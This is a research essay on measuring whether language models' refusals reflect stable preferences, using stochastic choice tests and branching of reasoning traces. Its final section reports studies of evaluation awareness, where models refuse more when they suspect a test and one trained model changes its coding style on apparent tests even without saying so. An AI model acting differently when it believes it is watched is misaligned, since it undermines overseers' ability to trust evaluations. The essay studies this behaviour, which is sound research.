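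No published study appears to have tested whether refusals satisfy regularity. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (2025) uses the same basic design for other decisions, comparing a model's choices between two options before and after a decoy is added. Rajput and colleagues found no attraction effect when they added labels to the lists they gave Jev, a commercial model that sorts texts into categories. Adding a label that resembled the wrong answer took probability mainly from that answer, which raised the odds of the correct one by about 10%. Adding a label that resembled the correct answer had no detectable effect on the odds. A change in these odds violates the Luce rule but not necessarily regularity, because both original options can still lose probability.

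Pooling also preserves regularity better than it preserves the Luce rule. If a model satisfies regularity on every request, so does the average, provided that each menu covers the same requests in the same proportions. But the most common choice in the pooled data can change even when no individual's most common choice does. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) gives an example in which one person chooses x over y 20% of the time and another does so 70% of the time. When z is added to the menu, these rates rise to 30% and 80%. The average rises from 45% to 55%, so x becomes the pooled favourite although neither person's favourite has changed. Both people violate regularity here, so pooling did not create that violation. A tester who averaged over requests could similarly report that a new option made a model mostly refuse, when the most common response to each request had stayed the same.

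### Looking for cycles

Three equally likely rankings can produce a cycle in which each option beats the next two-thirds of the time. This cycle violates weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, x also beats z at least half the time. Any model with one ranking and errors in less than half of its choices satisfies this condition. A cycle would therefore be evidence against a single utility with symmetric error and for a mixture of rankings.

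Random preference has a limit of its own, called the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

The reason is that no ranking can agree with all three comparisons. Each draw contributes at most 2 to the total, so the average can't be higher. A cycle of two-thirds majorities reaches the limit exactly. Any stronger cycle rules out random preference as well:

| x over y | y over z | z over x | Sum | One ranking, errors under 50% | Mixture of rankings |
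|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 40% | 1.6 | Possible | Possible |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.8 | Impossible | Possible |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 2.1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 100% | 100% | 40% | 2.4 | Possible | Impossible |

Error could produce the last row only if its rate differed between pairs, at zero for two of them and 40% for the third. Neither a constant tremble nor graded error with equal, independent noise can produce that row, because both satisfy the triangle inequality.

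If a tester predicts in advance a cycle of three options in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time, about 85 samples of each pair give an 80% chance of showing that all three rates are above one half. With more than three options, the tester has to check every set of three. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains that the triangle inequalities are a complete test of pairwise choices among up to five options, but that six options require 910 constraints and seven require 87,472. For larger sets, it is easier to have a computer search directly for a weighted average of the choices of error-free choosers that matches the observed choice probabilities. Such an average exists exactly when the probabilities fit random utility, under the definition used in *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (Stoye, 2019).

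#### What the tests found in people

Amos Tversky's 1969 experiment is the classic report of cycles in human choice. He asked people to choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from five gambles. But he had selected eight of 18 volunteers because a pilot study suggested they were prone to inconsistent choices. *Testing transitivity of preferences* adds that Tversky used the wrong statistical test. When Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the data in 1985, only one of the violations of weak stochastic transitivity was statistically significant.

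Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober ran a larger test in 2011, with 18 people and three sets of five gambles. Of the 54 sets of choices, 34 satisfied both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequalities perfectly. Among the others, three significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity and two violated the triangle inequalities, about as many as chance would produce. The test was demanding because only about 5% of possible combinations of choice probabilities for five options fit a mixture of rankings.

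These data show that people's choices are orderly, but not whether each person has one ranking or several. Only a cycle that still satisfied the triangle inequalities would be evidence for several rankings. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, found that pattern in 4 of the 26 people in the two studies combined. Few of the violations in either study were statistically significant, so sampling error could explain some or all of those four cases.

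#### What the tests found in language models

Wasson, Song and colleagues ran both tests on five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off (*Do large language models rank moral values?*, 2026). Each question described two wrongs, such as a betrayal of loyalty and a physical injury, and asked which was worse. The wrongs came from seven moral categories. Wasson and colleagues read the choice probabilities directly from the first token. Testing each model at six levels of severity and in both orders gave 60 complete sets of pairwise choices.

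In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's choices at least half the time in every pair. Only 8 sets met a 90% threshold, and GPT-5.2 produced 6 of them. A mixture of rankings fit only 13 sets.

This favours one ranking over several less strongly than it first appears to. The 47 sets that no mixture fits also count against a constant tremble and against graded error with equal noise. The single ranking does better partly because the test lets the error rate vary freely between pairs, up to 50%. Wasson and colleagues' counts also don't show how badly each set failed, and with seven options a set can fail by slightly violating just one of thousands of constraints.

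Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm went from the worst category in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. Order can also produce a ranking when the model has no preference among the categories. If a tester always lists them in the same sequence, a model that always picks the first one will seem to have perfectly transitive preferences, and reversing the sequence will reverse its ranking.

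When Wasson and colleagues averaged over severity levels and orders, four of the five models appeared to fit both a single ranking and a mixture. Gemini was one of the four, although no mixture fit any of its 12 sets separately. Averaging moves probabilities towards 50%, where the triangle inequalities are easier to satisfy, so a tester should check for cycles before pooling the data.

Other studies find more consistent choices. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a single ranking for each topic predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices across seven models, and the choices passed checks for transitivity. That accuracy may mostly reflect pairs with a clear winner. By contrast, the choices Chawla and colleagues collected from GPT-OSS 20B about whom to sacrifice included a cycle. A mixture of rankings can explain the cycle only if the three rates at which the model chose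 each option over the next add up to no more than 2.

None of these experiments included refusing as an option. A test for refusals would have a model choose between refusing, helping partially and helping fully with the same request, two options at a time, with each pair shown in both orders. No such study appears to exist.

### When a new menu is also a new prompt

Adding an option, or moving one step up a ladder of harm, changes the prompt's wording as well as the choice, and wording can have a large effect. When Rajput and colleagues gave a small open model the full list of options in its prompt, one extra option typically changed the odds between the original two by a factor of two to three. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) found that models tended to refuse more when the prompt did not force a choice. Under these freer prompts, Llama 2 13B refused 74% of the time on a task about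 offensiveness, though rewording hardly affected refusals on a language-inference task. Telling a model to pick one option from a list may therefore produce fewer refusals than making the same request in an ordinary conversation.

The simplest safeguard is to write several versions of every menu and measure how much the refusal rate varies among versions that offer the same options. The effect of adding an option should count as evidence only if it is clearly larger than this variation. The comparison also tests the habit-of-wording account, which predicts that a paraphrase can shift refusals as much as a change in the options.

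Another control is to mention the new option but say that it is unavailable. If refusals rise just as much as when the model can choose the option, the mention is probably causing the rise. This is plausible, since *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (2026) describes a "phantom" attraction effect in people, in which an inferior option they can see but not choose still makes the better one more popular. The control is imperfect because saying that partial help is unavailable may itself suggest that the request is dangerous.

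Economists face a similar problem when two ways of asking about the same preference disagree. People often choose a safer gamble over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one, which many researchers have taken as evidence that stable preferences don't exist. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that stable preferences can produce this mismatch if the two methods are noisy in different ways. They analysed 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones, and found that 80–90% were consistent with stable preferences. But when they linked each person's choices to their valuations and assumed that the noise followed a bell curve, they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The rejections could be due to unstable preferences or to a wrong assumption about the noise.

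Part of their analysis applies directly to a single model. If a chooser has stable preferences and symmetric noise, it must pick the same option more than half the time under both methods, though the rates may differ. A model that refuses the lock question in 70% of ordinary conversations should therefore choose "refuse" from a list more than half the time. If it chose "refuse" only 30% of the time, either its preferences are not stable or the list has turned the request into a different choice.

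## Repeating a choice within the same state

The tests so far count how often a model chooses each option across separate samples. Another approach is to check whether choices made close together agree. If a person answers the same question differently twice within a few minutes, one of the answers was probably a mistake, because preferences rarely change that fast. If the answers agree within each session but differ between sessions, the preference itself has probably changed. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum and his colleagues used this idea to build the true-and-error model, which estimates errors and changes in preference separately.

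### The true-and-error model

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, divides an experiment into blocks. In each block, a person faces the same choice between A and B twice, with other questions in between. The person truly prefers one of the two throughout a block but may prefer the other in the next block. Let p be the probability that the person truly prefers B in a given block. Each time the choice appears, the person picks the wrong option with probability e, which is less than one half, and errors are independent.

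A person can choose B both times in two ways. Either they truly prefer B and make no errors, or they truly prefer A and make two:

P(BB) = p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e²

To choose A and then B, they must make exactly one error, whichever option they prefer:

P(AB) = p × e(1 − e) + (1 − p) × (1 − e)e = e(1 − e)

P(BA) is the same. Because p has dropped out, the probability of a switch within a block depends only on the error rate. If a person switches in 18% of blocks, then 2e(1 − e) = 0.18, and the error rate is 10%.

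Now take p = 0.63 and e = 0.11. The person chooses B about 60% of the time overall (0.63 × 0.89 + 0.37 × 0.11). The table compares the pairs of choices we would see with those of someone who also chooses B 60% of the time but makes every choice independently:

| Choices in one block | True-and-error model | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|
| B both times | 50% | 36% |
| A both times | 30% | 16% |
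| One of each | 20% | 48% |

A researcher can also calculate e and p from the data. A switching rate of 19.6% gives e = 0.11, which gives p = (0.60 − 0.11) / (1 − 2 × 0.11) = 0.63. If p is 1, the person always prefers B, and an error rate of 40% produces the right-hand column exactly. Repeated choices are therefore independent when the person has a single true preference and all the variation is error.

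Birnbaum (2023), in *Dominance and transitivity*, used repetition to find out why people sometimes choose a plainly worse gamble. One gamble paid $10, $9 or $8, depending on the colour of a marble, and the other paid $8 for every colour. About 25% of the choices were for the sure $8. If all of these had been errors at a single rate, about 14 of the 220 participants would have chosen it both times, but 34 did. Using his model, Birnbaum estimates that 18% of participants systematically chose the worse gamble. He suspects that they were looking for a safe option without comparing the prizes. He warns against reading too much into calling these preferences "true", because they may depend on the context and may disappear if someone points out the mistake.

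Pairs and larger patterns of choices can also reveal cycles that are not visible in the totals. Birnbaum imagines two people who each compare options A, B and C in 100 blocks. Their totals are nearly identical: each person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A about two-thirds of the time. The first person follows one of three consistent rankings in each block. The second has cyclic preferences in every block, in one direction 66 times and in the other 34 times. Both sets of totals satisfy the triangle inequality, so passing that test does not show that a chooser's preferences are consistent at any given moment.

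### The dispute over independent choices

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's 2011 test of transitivity treated each choice as an independent draw from a person's mixture of rankings. Birnbaum argued that people's choices are not independent, and reanalysed data from 327 people who had made the same ten choices twice. For one choice, 181 people took the safer gamble both times and 75 took the riskier one both times, whereas independence predicts about 143 and 37. The true-and-error model fitted all ten choices, and independence fitted none.

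However, this comparison pools different people. If some people always prefer safe gambles and others always prefer risky ones, their combined choices will violate independence even if nobody's preferences change.

*Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) provides better evidence that individuals change. In three experiments, 136 students chose between gambles over two sessions a week apart. Each set of five gambles gave ten pairs, and each pair appeared twice in a block with the positions swapped, for 20 responses per block. Eighteen students reversed all 20 responses between one block and another at least once. One student finished the first session with 60 responses that fitted three consistent rankings, one for each set of gambles, and reversed all 60 in the second session.

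If choices were independent, the chance of reversing all 20 between two given blocks would be less than one in a million. Even if every student had completed 20 blocks, giving many pairs to compare, we would expect fewer than 0.1 complete reversals in the whole study, but Birnbaum and Bahra counted 410. A student who holds one ranking for several blocks and the opposite ranking for several others produces many reversed pairs, so the 410 reversals are not all separate changes of mind. Still, neither independent errors around a fixed ranking nor a new ranking drawn for every choice can explain them.

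Most students changed less. In the first experiment, they gave the same answer 86% of the time within a block and 80% of the time between blocks. In the third, which mixed the three sets of gambles, the figures were 77% and 75%.

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, defended the assumption of independence for the 2011 data. Those data came from 18 people who saw each pair of gambles 20 times in a single session. Cha and colleagues counted how often each person switched from one presentation of a pair to the next, and found a significant departure from independence in about 3% of 540 tests, no more than chance would produce.

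Birnbaum found that 15 of the 18 people answered less consistently when two repetitions were further apart, and he later devised two statistics to test for such changes. Cha and colleagues objected that nobody had established how often these statistics give false alarms. In their simulations, the false-alarm rate depended on the choice probabilities and even on which option they coded as 1. They also found that no participant had significant results in all three sets of gambles, although the sets were mixed in the same session.

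Birnbaum replied that the false-alarm rates in those simulations were close to the intended rate, at 4.2% to 5.6% for a 5% test. Of the 108 tests on the 2011 data, 29 were significant, when chance would produce about five. With only 20 repetitions of each choice, a real change could easily fail to show up in all three sets. The test the data passed also examines one pair of gambles at a time, so it can miss a change in preference that affects several pairs together.

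The true-and-error model has to assume that true preferences stay fixed within a block. If they could change at any moment, the model would fit any data, because every switch could be a change of mind. The most serious objection is that researchers choose where the blocks begin and end, and participants have no way of knowing where, as Cha and colleagues point out. Fixed blocks make the model testable, since switches from A to B must then be as common as switches from B to A, but this does not show that the blocks are in the right places.

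The complete reversals are strong evidence that some people's preferences change during an experiment, but it is less clear how common this is in the 2011 data. Cha and colleagues note that even if a person's mixture of rankings changes over time, the average still satisfies the triangle inequality, though they needed independence for their statistical test.

Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, later extended the model to let preferences drift gradually between sessions. They distinguish replications, which are interchangeable presentations within a session, from repetitions in later sessions, when the person may have learned something. This distinction also matters for language models.

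### Why separate calls cannot reveal a mixture

A tester who sends the lock question to a model in ten new conversations gets ten independent answers. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so if the model has a mixed disposition, it enters a new state each time. Let p now be the chance of entering a state that favours refusing, and e the chance of then choosing against that state. The refusal probability is

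q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The probability of any number of refusals in a given number of calls depends only on q. Even ten thousand calls would only make the estimate of q more precise, and many combinations of p and e give the same q. The table shows three that give 0.7:

| | Error only (p = 1, e = 0.3) | Mixture only (p = 0.7, e = 0) | Both (p = 0.75, e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate calls both refuse | 49% | 49% | 49% |
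| Two choices in the same state both refuse | 49% | 70% | 61% |
| Two choices in the same state differ | 42% | 0% | 18% |
| Two choices in the same state both help | 9% | 30% | 21% |

Birnbaum uses a hypothetical set of 200 blocks to make the same point about people. Once he assumed that choices were independent, a mixture of preferences without error and a single preference with errors led to identical predictions. Separate calls can produce related answers by accident, for example if the provider updates the model halfway through the test. This dependence would not be evidence about the model's preferences.

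To separate error from a mixture, a tester needs choices that share a state, meaning something in common beyond the prompt. Apart from small rounding differences, calls to a language model with the same prompt and settings diverge only through the tokens that the decoder draws, so any difference in state must come from the text sampled so far. The tester can copy that text exactly. In this respect, the test is easier to run on a model than on a person, whose mood an experimenter can't copy.

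If a tester asks the question twice in the same conversation to get two choices in one state, the model's first answer becomes part of the input for the second, and the model may simply repeat it. Suppose a model always prefers to refuse and has a 30% error rate, but copies its first answer half the time and otherwise chooses again independently. It would switch in only 21% of conversations. The true-and-error model would fit these data perfectly, with p = 0.76 and e = 0.12, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model favours helping in 24% of conversations. Asking again could also make the model switch more often, if it takes the repeated question as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

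Researchers who study people put other questions between the two presentations to make the first answer harder to remember. This is less likely to work with a language model, because the first answer is still in its context.

### Branching from a partial response

A better method is to stop the model partway through a response, save the text, and draw several continuations from that point, each in its own call. These branches share everything up to that point, and none of them contains another branch's answer. In Birnbaum and Wan's terms, the branches are replications, while successive turns in a conversation are repetitions. One published study, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, has branched several answers from each reasoning trace, but the rest of this design is a proposal.

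For the lock question, a tester could save ten partial responses, called starts, and draw ten branches from each. Under all three accounts in the table above, about 70 of the 100 branches would refuse on average. The difference is in how the refusals cluster:

| Account | Typical number of refusals from each of the ten starts | Two branches from the same start agree | Two branches from different starts agree |
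|---|---|---|---|
| Error only | 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 58% | 58% |
| Mixture only | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 58% |
| Both | 10, 10, 9, 9, 9, 9, 8, 3, 2, 1 | 82% | 58% |

The chance that at least one of the ten starts leads to two or fewer refusals is less than 2% if all the variation comes from error, and about 93% if the model has a mixed disposition and a 10% error rate. Ten starts are therefore enough to tell these two accounts apart.

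The 100 branches from ten starts are not enough to estimate p, the probability that a given state occurs. They contain only ten independent draws of the state, so they estimate p no more precisely than ten separate samples estimate a refusal probability. The tester needs more starts to improve the estimate, because extra branches from the same start share its state.

A model may also make errors more often in one state than in the other. Birnbaum shows that two presentations of a choice are then not enough to estimate p. In his example, 65 of 100 people choose A twice, 15 choose B twice and 20 switch, 10 in each direction. If everyone has the same error rate, the estimated share who truly prefer A is 82%. If the rate can differ between those who prefer A and those who prefer B, any share from about 65% to 85% fits the data perfectly. With two states, a tester needs at least three branches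 per start to estimate both error rates, and ten make the estimates much more reliable.

The results also depend on where the tester stops the response. If the saved text is empty, the branches are just separate calls. If it already contains "I can't", nearly all the branches will refuse, whether the model has a preference or only a habit of wording. The saved text should therefore end before the model announces its decision. This is hard with a model that answers without a reasoning trace and commits to an answer in its first few words. The tester must also be able to make the model continue from the saved text. Open models allow this, but a provider that hides the reasoning trace may not.

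Branching from a known point answers part of the objection about blocks, because the tester knows exactly which text the branches share. But the model can still change its view after the split. If it starts a branch favouring refusal and then thinks of the locked-out tenant, the analysis counts the change as error, even if it came from reasoning.

A tester can also make the opposite mistake of treating a misunderstanding as a stable preference in that state. If the saved reasoning trace misreads the lock question as a question about breaking into a car, every branch inherits the error and the refusals cluster. Branching separates variation that arises before the split from variation that arises after it, but the tester has to read the traces or vary the requests to tell whether the earlier variation reflects different values or a shared misunderstanding.

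### Asking different questions in the same state

A stronger version of the design, also a proposal, gives the model several requests in the same state. Suppose one user is locked out of their own flat and another wants to enter a neighbour's flat unnoticed, and a model refuses the first request 30% of the time and the second 70% of the time. As with the ladders of harm, we can't tell from the rates alone whether the model has fixed values with graded error or draws a threshold for each state.

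The combinations of answers can. If a model's threshold is low enough to refuse the locked-out tenant, it must also refuse the intruder. A model with a drawn threshold and no errors therefore never refuses the milder request while granting the harsher one. With independent errors around fixed values, this happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of states:

| Answers in the same state | Fixed values, independent errors | Drawn threshold, no errors | Drawn threshold, 5% errors |
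|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses both | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Refuses only the harsher request | 49% | 40% | 43% |
| Grants both | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Refuses only the milder request | 9% | 0% | 3% |

A tester would need roughly 150 starts, with one branch for each request, for a good chance of telling 9% from 3%. Using more requests makes the test more demanding. Six requests of increasing harm have 64 possible combinations of refusing and helping, and a single threshold allows only seven of them. The complete reversals that Birnbaum and Bahra found are persuasive for a similar reason, because the choices in all ten pairs of gambles changed together.

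Different requests cannot easily share a state, because a trace about the tenant's request makes little sense as the start of an answer to the intruder. The tester can first ask the model for a short passage on how it approaches questions about locks and home security, save that passage, and then add a different request in each branch. Writing the passage may make the model more cautious, so the tester should also measure how often the model refuses each request without the passage. If the passage states a rule, such as never explaining how to open a lock, the branches may only show that the model follows its own text.

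The same data show how often each combination of answers would occur by chance. The tester can pair the answer to the milder request from one passage with the answer to the harsher request from another, so that the two answers come from different states. If the model refuses only the milder request as often within a passage as between passages, the passages do not set a common threshold.

That result would not rule out every kind of mixture. A model might treat burglary as the more serious harm in one state and violence in another, and so rank the same requests differently, in which case one threshold could not describe both states. A tester can look for this by including requests that involve different kinds of harm and checking which ones the model tends to refuse together.

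Branching can also distinguish the two models in Fishburn's example, which have the same choice probabilities on every menu but pair the refusals with different kinds of help. From each saved passage, a tester could run one branch where the model must choose between the two refusals and another where it must choose between the two kinds of help. The plain refusal would always occur with the warning in the first model and never in the second. If the tester instead paired answers from separate calls, the two would occur together a quarter of the time in both models.

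## Where reasoning models settle whether to refuse

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Kureha Yamaguchi, Benjamin Etheridge and Andy Arditi tested part of this design by branching answers from the reasoning traces of four open models. Three of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, are distilled models, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output. OpenAI trained the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, with reinforcement learning and taught it to reason about safety policies in its trace.

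### Variation between traces and within them

For each prompt, Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five reasoning traces at temperature 0.6, then five answers from each trace. For this test, they added 500 borderline prompts to the original 1,946 harmful or borderline ones, because GPT-OSS-20B refused so many of the originals. GPT-OSS-20B, which was also one of the tested models, gave each answer a compliance score from 0 to 1. Refusals scored 0, and other answers scored higher the more specific and convincing they were.

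Branching makes it possible to split the variation in a model's answers into two parts. Let q be the refusal probability for a prompt, and q(t) the refusal probability for answers that follow a particular trace t. Then

q(1 − q) = average of q(t)(1 − q(t)) + variance of q(t)

The left side is the total variance, counting a refusal as 1 and anything else as 0. The average on the right is the variation within traces, which remains when every answer follows the same trace. The variance of q(t) is the variation between traces. For the lock question, with a refusal probability of 0.7, the total is 0.21:

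| Account | Within traces | Between traces |
|---|---|---|
| Error only, made after the trace | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mixture only | 0 | 0.21 |
| Mixture with 10% errors after the trace | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Yamaguchi and colleagues reported a simpler comparison. For each prompt, they calculated the standard deviation of the compliance scores across all the answers, and then among answers from the same trace. These are the averages over all prompts:

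| Model | Mean compliance score | Standard deviation, all answers | Standard deviation, same trace | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 | 93% |

GPT-OSS-20B varies little to begin with, and hardly at all once it has written its trace. For the other models, the averages don't show how much of the variance lies between traces. If fixing the trace halved the standard deviation on every prompt, three-quarters of the variance would lie between traces. The average standard deviation would also halve if fixing the trace removed all the variation on half of a set of equally variable prompts and none on the rest, but then only half of the variance would lie between traces.

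Small samples also exaggerate the fall, because five answers are more likely than 25 to agree by chance. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time regardless of its reasoning trace, and every answer scores either 0 or 1. The expected standard deviation is then about 0.28 for 25 answers and 0.17 for five, a fall of about 38%, the same as Qwen3-8B's. If the model failed to refuse even less often, chance could produce a fall of up to 59%. Only GPT-OSS-20B's fall is too large to arise this way.

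Individual prompts are better evidence. All four models refused some prompts about half the time overall, but their answers from the same trace almost always agreed. For one request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues drew ten answers from each of five traces of the DeepSeek Llama model. It refused every time after three of the traces and helped every time after the other two. If each answer had been an independent coin toss, this result would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion chance, so even a search through thousands of prompts would not find one by luck. GPT-OSS-20B's answers split the same way on a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger suicidal feelings.

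A finished reasoning trace often contains the decision about whether to refuse. For example, one of GPT-OSS-20B's traces ends with "Must refuse". Any mistake in the trace also carries over to every answer generated from it. To learn more, a tester has to cut the trace before the model reaches its conclusion.

### How early the outcome settles

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the DeepSeek Llama model and GPT-OSS-20B, using 32 prompts per model on which the outcome clearly depended on the trace. They cut each trace after every sentence and, from each cut, had the model write the rest of the trace and the answer ten times. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcomes gradually became more uniform over the course of the trace. In the DeepSeek model, most of the variation disappeared early, often after the first sentence.

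They then took opening sentences from the DeepSeek Llama model's own traces and drew 15 completions from each. They also gave the same openings to the DeepSeek Qwen model. The table shows some of the average compliance scores, with the openings shortened:

| Request | Opening of the trace | Llama model | Qwen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity theft | "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft" | 0.00 | 0.13 |
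| Identity theft | "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft" | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hoax website | "the user is asking me to create a hoax website" | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hoax website | "I need to create a hoax website" | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Stealing personal data | "figure out how someone might go about stealing" | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Stealing personal data | "trying to figure out how to steal" | 0.48 | 0.65 |

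Yamaguchi and colleagues describe such openings as semantically very similar, but many differ in whether they mention someone making a request. Across the six requests for which they give results, the Llama model's average score never exceeded 0.07 after the nine openings that describe someone as asking for something. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.99 after the fourteen that go straight to the harmful task without mentioning a user. The first sentence may therefore settle whether another person's motives come up in the rest of the trace. Wording seems to matter too, since the scores after the two openings about stealing personal data were 0.98 and 0.48, though neither mentions a user.

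The two models' scores for the same opening never differed by more than 0.40. Both learned from the traces of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and may have picked up the same associations between openings and refusals. But the openings might affect any model in much the same way, and Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test them on a model that learned from a different model's traces.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that outcomes settle early in a wider range of prompts. They sampled eight traces per prompt from each of four open models, including Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, then cut the traces at several points and drew eight answers from each cut. Their measure of disagreement is 0 if the answers from a cut all agree and 1 if refusal and help are equally likely. After 20% of the trace, disagreement was already below 0.2 in every model. For a single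 cut, 0.2 means the more likely outcome has about a 95% chance.

The choice of prompts probably explains why this seems to conflict with the gradual change that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in GPT-OSS-20B. Ri and colleagues averaged over all their prompts, including many that a model would refuse or answer regardless of what it wrote in its trace. Yamaguchi and colleagues selected prompts where the trace affected whether the model refused.

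The outcome is partly predictable even earlier. Ri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal state at the first token of the trace. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier picked out the refused one 84–95% of the time. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports more than 99% for seven models, using the last token of the prompt and no random sampling. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar early signal for decisions about whether to use a software tool.

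These results concern differences between prompts, so they don't contradict the branching experiments. The model's internal state at the end of the lock question may set the chance of refusing at 70%, but whether a given sample is a refusal still depends on the tokens drawn afterwards.

A trace can also appear to waver when the outcome is no longer in doubt. Ri and colleagues had three large commercial models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards help, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces switched sides at least once. For each switch, they drew 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. About three-quarters of the switches came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed, and 71–92% had no statistically significant effect. A switch in a trace is therefore weak evidence that the model is moving between states. The switches that did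 have an effect nearly always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested.

The models in these branching experiments have at most 20 billion parameters. No published study appears to have branched a leading commercial model's reasoning traces to study refusals.

### What could differ between traces

If a reasoning trace determines the outcome, it shows when the model settled on refusing or helping, but not that the model's values differed between traces. In two traces about the lock question, the model might weigh a stranger's security against the user's convenience differently. It might also weigh them the same way but assume the user is a burglar in one trace and a tenant in the other. Or random sampling might produce "someone is asking" in one trace and "I need to figure out" in the other, and training has linked the first phrase to refusals.

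A tester could separate these explanations by changing the request or the opening of the trace:

| What differs between traces | The request states who is asking and why | The opening has new wording but the same meaning | A request from someone else follows the same opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Traces still lead to different outcomes | The outcome stays the same | Strict traces stay strict |
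| Beliefs about the user | Traces lead to the same outcome | The outcome stays the same | The effect disappears |
| An accidental phrase | Traces still lead to different outcomes | The outcome may change | The effect lasts if the phrase still fits |

The added fact has to establish who the user is without making the request harmless. If the request became harmless, every trace would lead to help, whatever the model's values. For example, the user could be a landlord who wants to enter a flat he owns while the tenant is away. If some traces still led to refusal and others to help, uncertainty about the user's identity could not explain the difference.

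*Why did my model do that?* describes an experiment of this kind on whistleblowing. Changing the part of the scenario that involved surveillance cut the rate of whistleblowing from 65% to 0%. A drop this large shows that the model was responding to the surveillance detail rather than blowing the whistle regardless of the circumstances.

The DeepSeek openings give mixed results on the rewording test. All nine that describe someone as asking led almost entirely to refusals despite their different wording, which suggests that the meaning matters. The two openings about stealing personal data differ much less in meaning but led to quite different scores, as we would expect if incidental wording affected the outcome. Nobody has reported results from the other two tests for these prompts.

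### When the model suspects a test

A reasoning model's belief about whether a request is real varies between traces. Sometimes the model writes that it suspects a test. Recognizing that one is being tested is called evaluation awareness, and Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied it in Qwen3-32B, an open model. They chose the 55 harmful requests from the FORTRESS collection that drew the most remarks about testing, and sampled each one 500 times. On 52 of these requests, the model refused in 63.3% of the 9,611 responses that mentioned a test and in 36.3% of the 16,389 that didn't.

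Some of this gap comes from differences between requests, since those that look most like tests may also be the most harmful. Weighting each request equally gives rates of 60.9% and 40.1%, which shrinks the gap from 27 percentage points to about 21. Even for a single request, the comparison is observational. A trace that already contains suspicion of the user may be more likely both to mention a test and to end in a refusal, without either causing the other.

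The type of test also matters. Across all 55 requests, the model refused 80% of the time when it wrote that the user was testing its limits, 43% when it wrote that the user was testing its abilities, and 35% when it mentioned no test. A model with stable values could produce this pattern if it ranks passing a safety test above helping, and helping a real user above refusing. Its refusals would then vary with its guess about the situation.

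For each of the 52 requests, Zhuang and Aranguri also took one response that had not mentioned a test, inserted a sentence at a random point in its trace, and drew 50 continuations. The model refused 58.7% of the time when the sentence suggested that the user might be "testing me", 48.8% when it said the user was testing the model's "ability to follow complex instructions", and 70.7% when it said the user was testing its "ability to refuse".

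The inserted text clearly affected the outcome, but it's less clear that a belief did. The word "refuse" could prompt a refusal regardless of what the model believes about the user. All 12 inserted sentences also raised the refusal rate above the 42% seen in the original responses. There was no neutral sentence for comparison, so the interruption itself may have caused part of the increase.

Removing the remarks was harder, because the model tended to make them again. When Zhuang and Aranguri cut traces just before a remark about testing and let the model continue, it made the same kind of remark in about two-thirds of the continuations, and more than half of these repeats came in the next sentence. This suggests that the suspicion was already present in how the model processed the prompt and the earlier text, and that the remark resulted from it. Models may differ here, since Zhuang and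 Aranguri cite earlier work on another open model, Kimi K2.5, in which the remark itself did affect the outcome.

Other evidence also suggests that a model's remark about being tested matters less than whatever produces it. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), Feng, Minegishi and colleagues estimate that such remarks explain only 4–10% of the change in refusals they measured in the open model QwQ-32B, and they point to an internal cause shared by the remarks and the refusals. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write code in a slightly different style when a task looked like a test. When they resampled the traces until no detectable mention of testing remained, the difference in style persisted, at 7 percentage points in their main model and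 65 in a smaller one.

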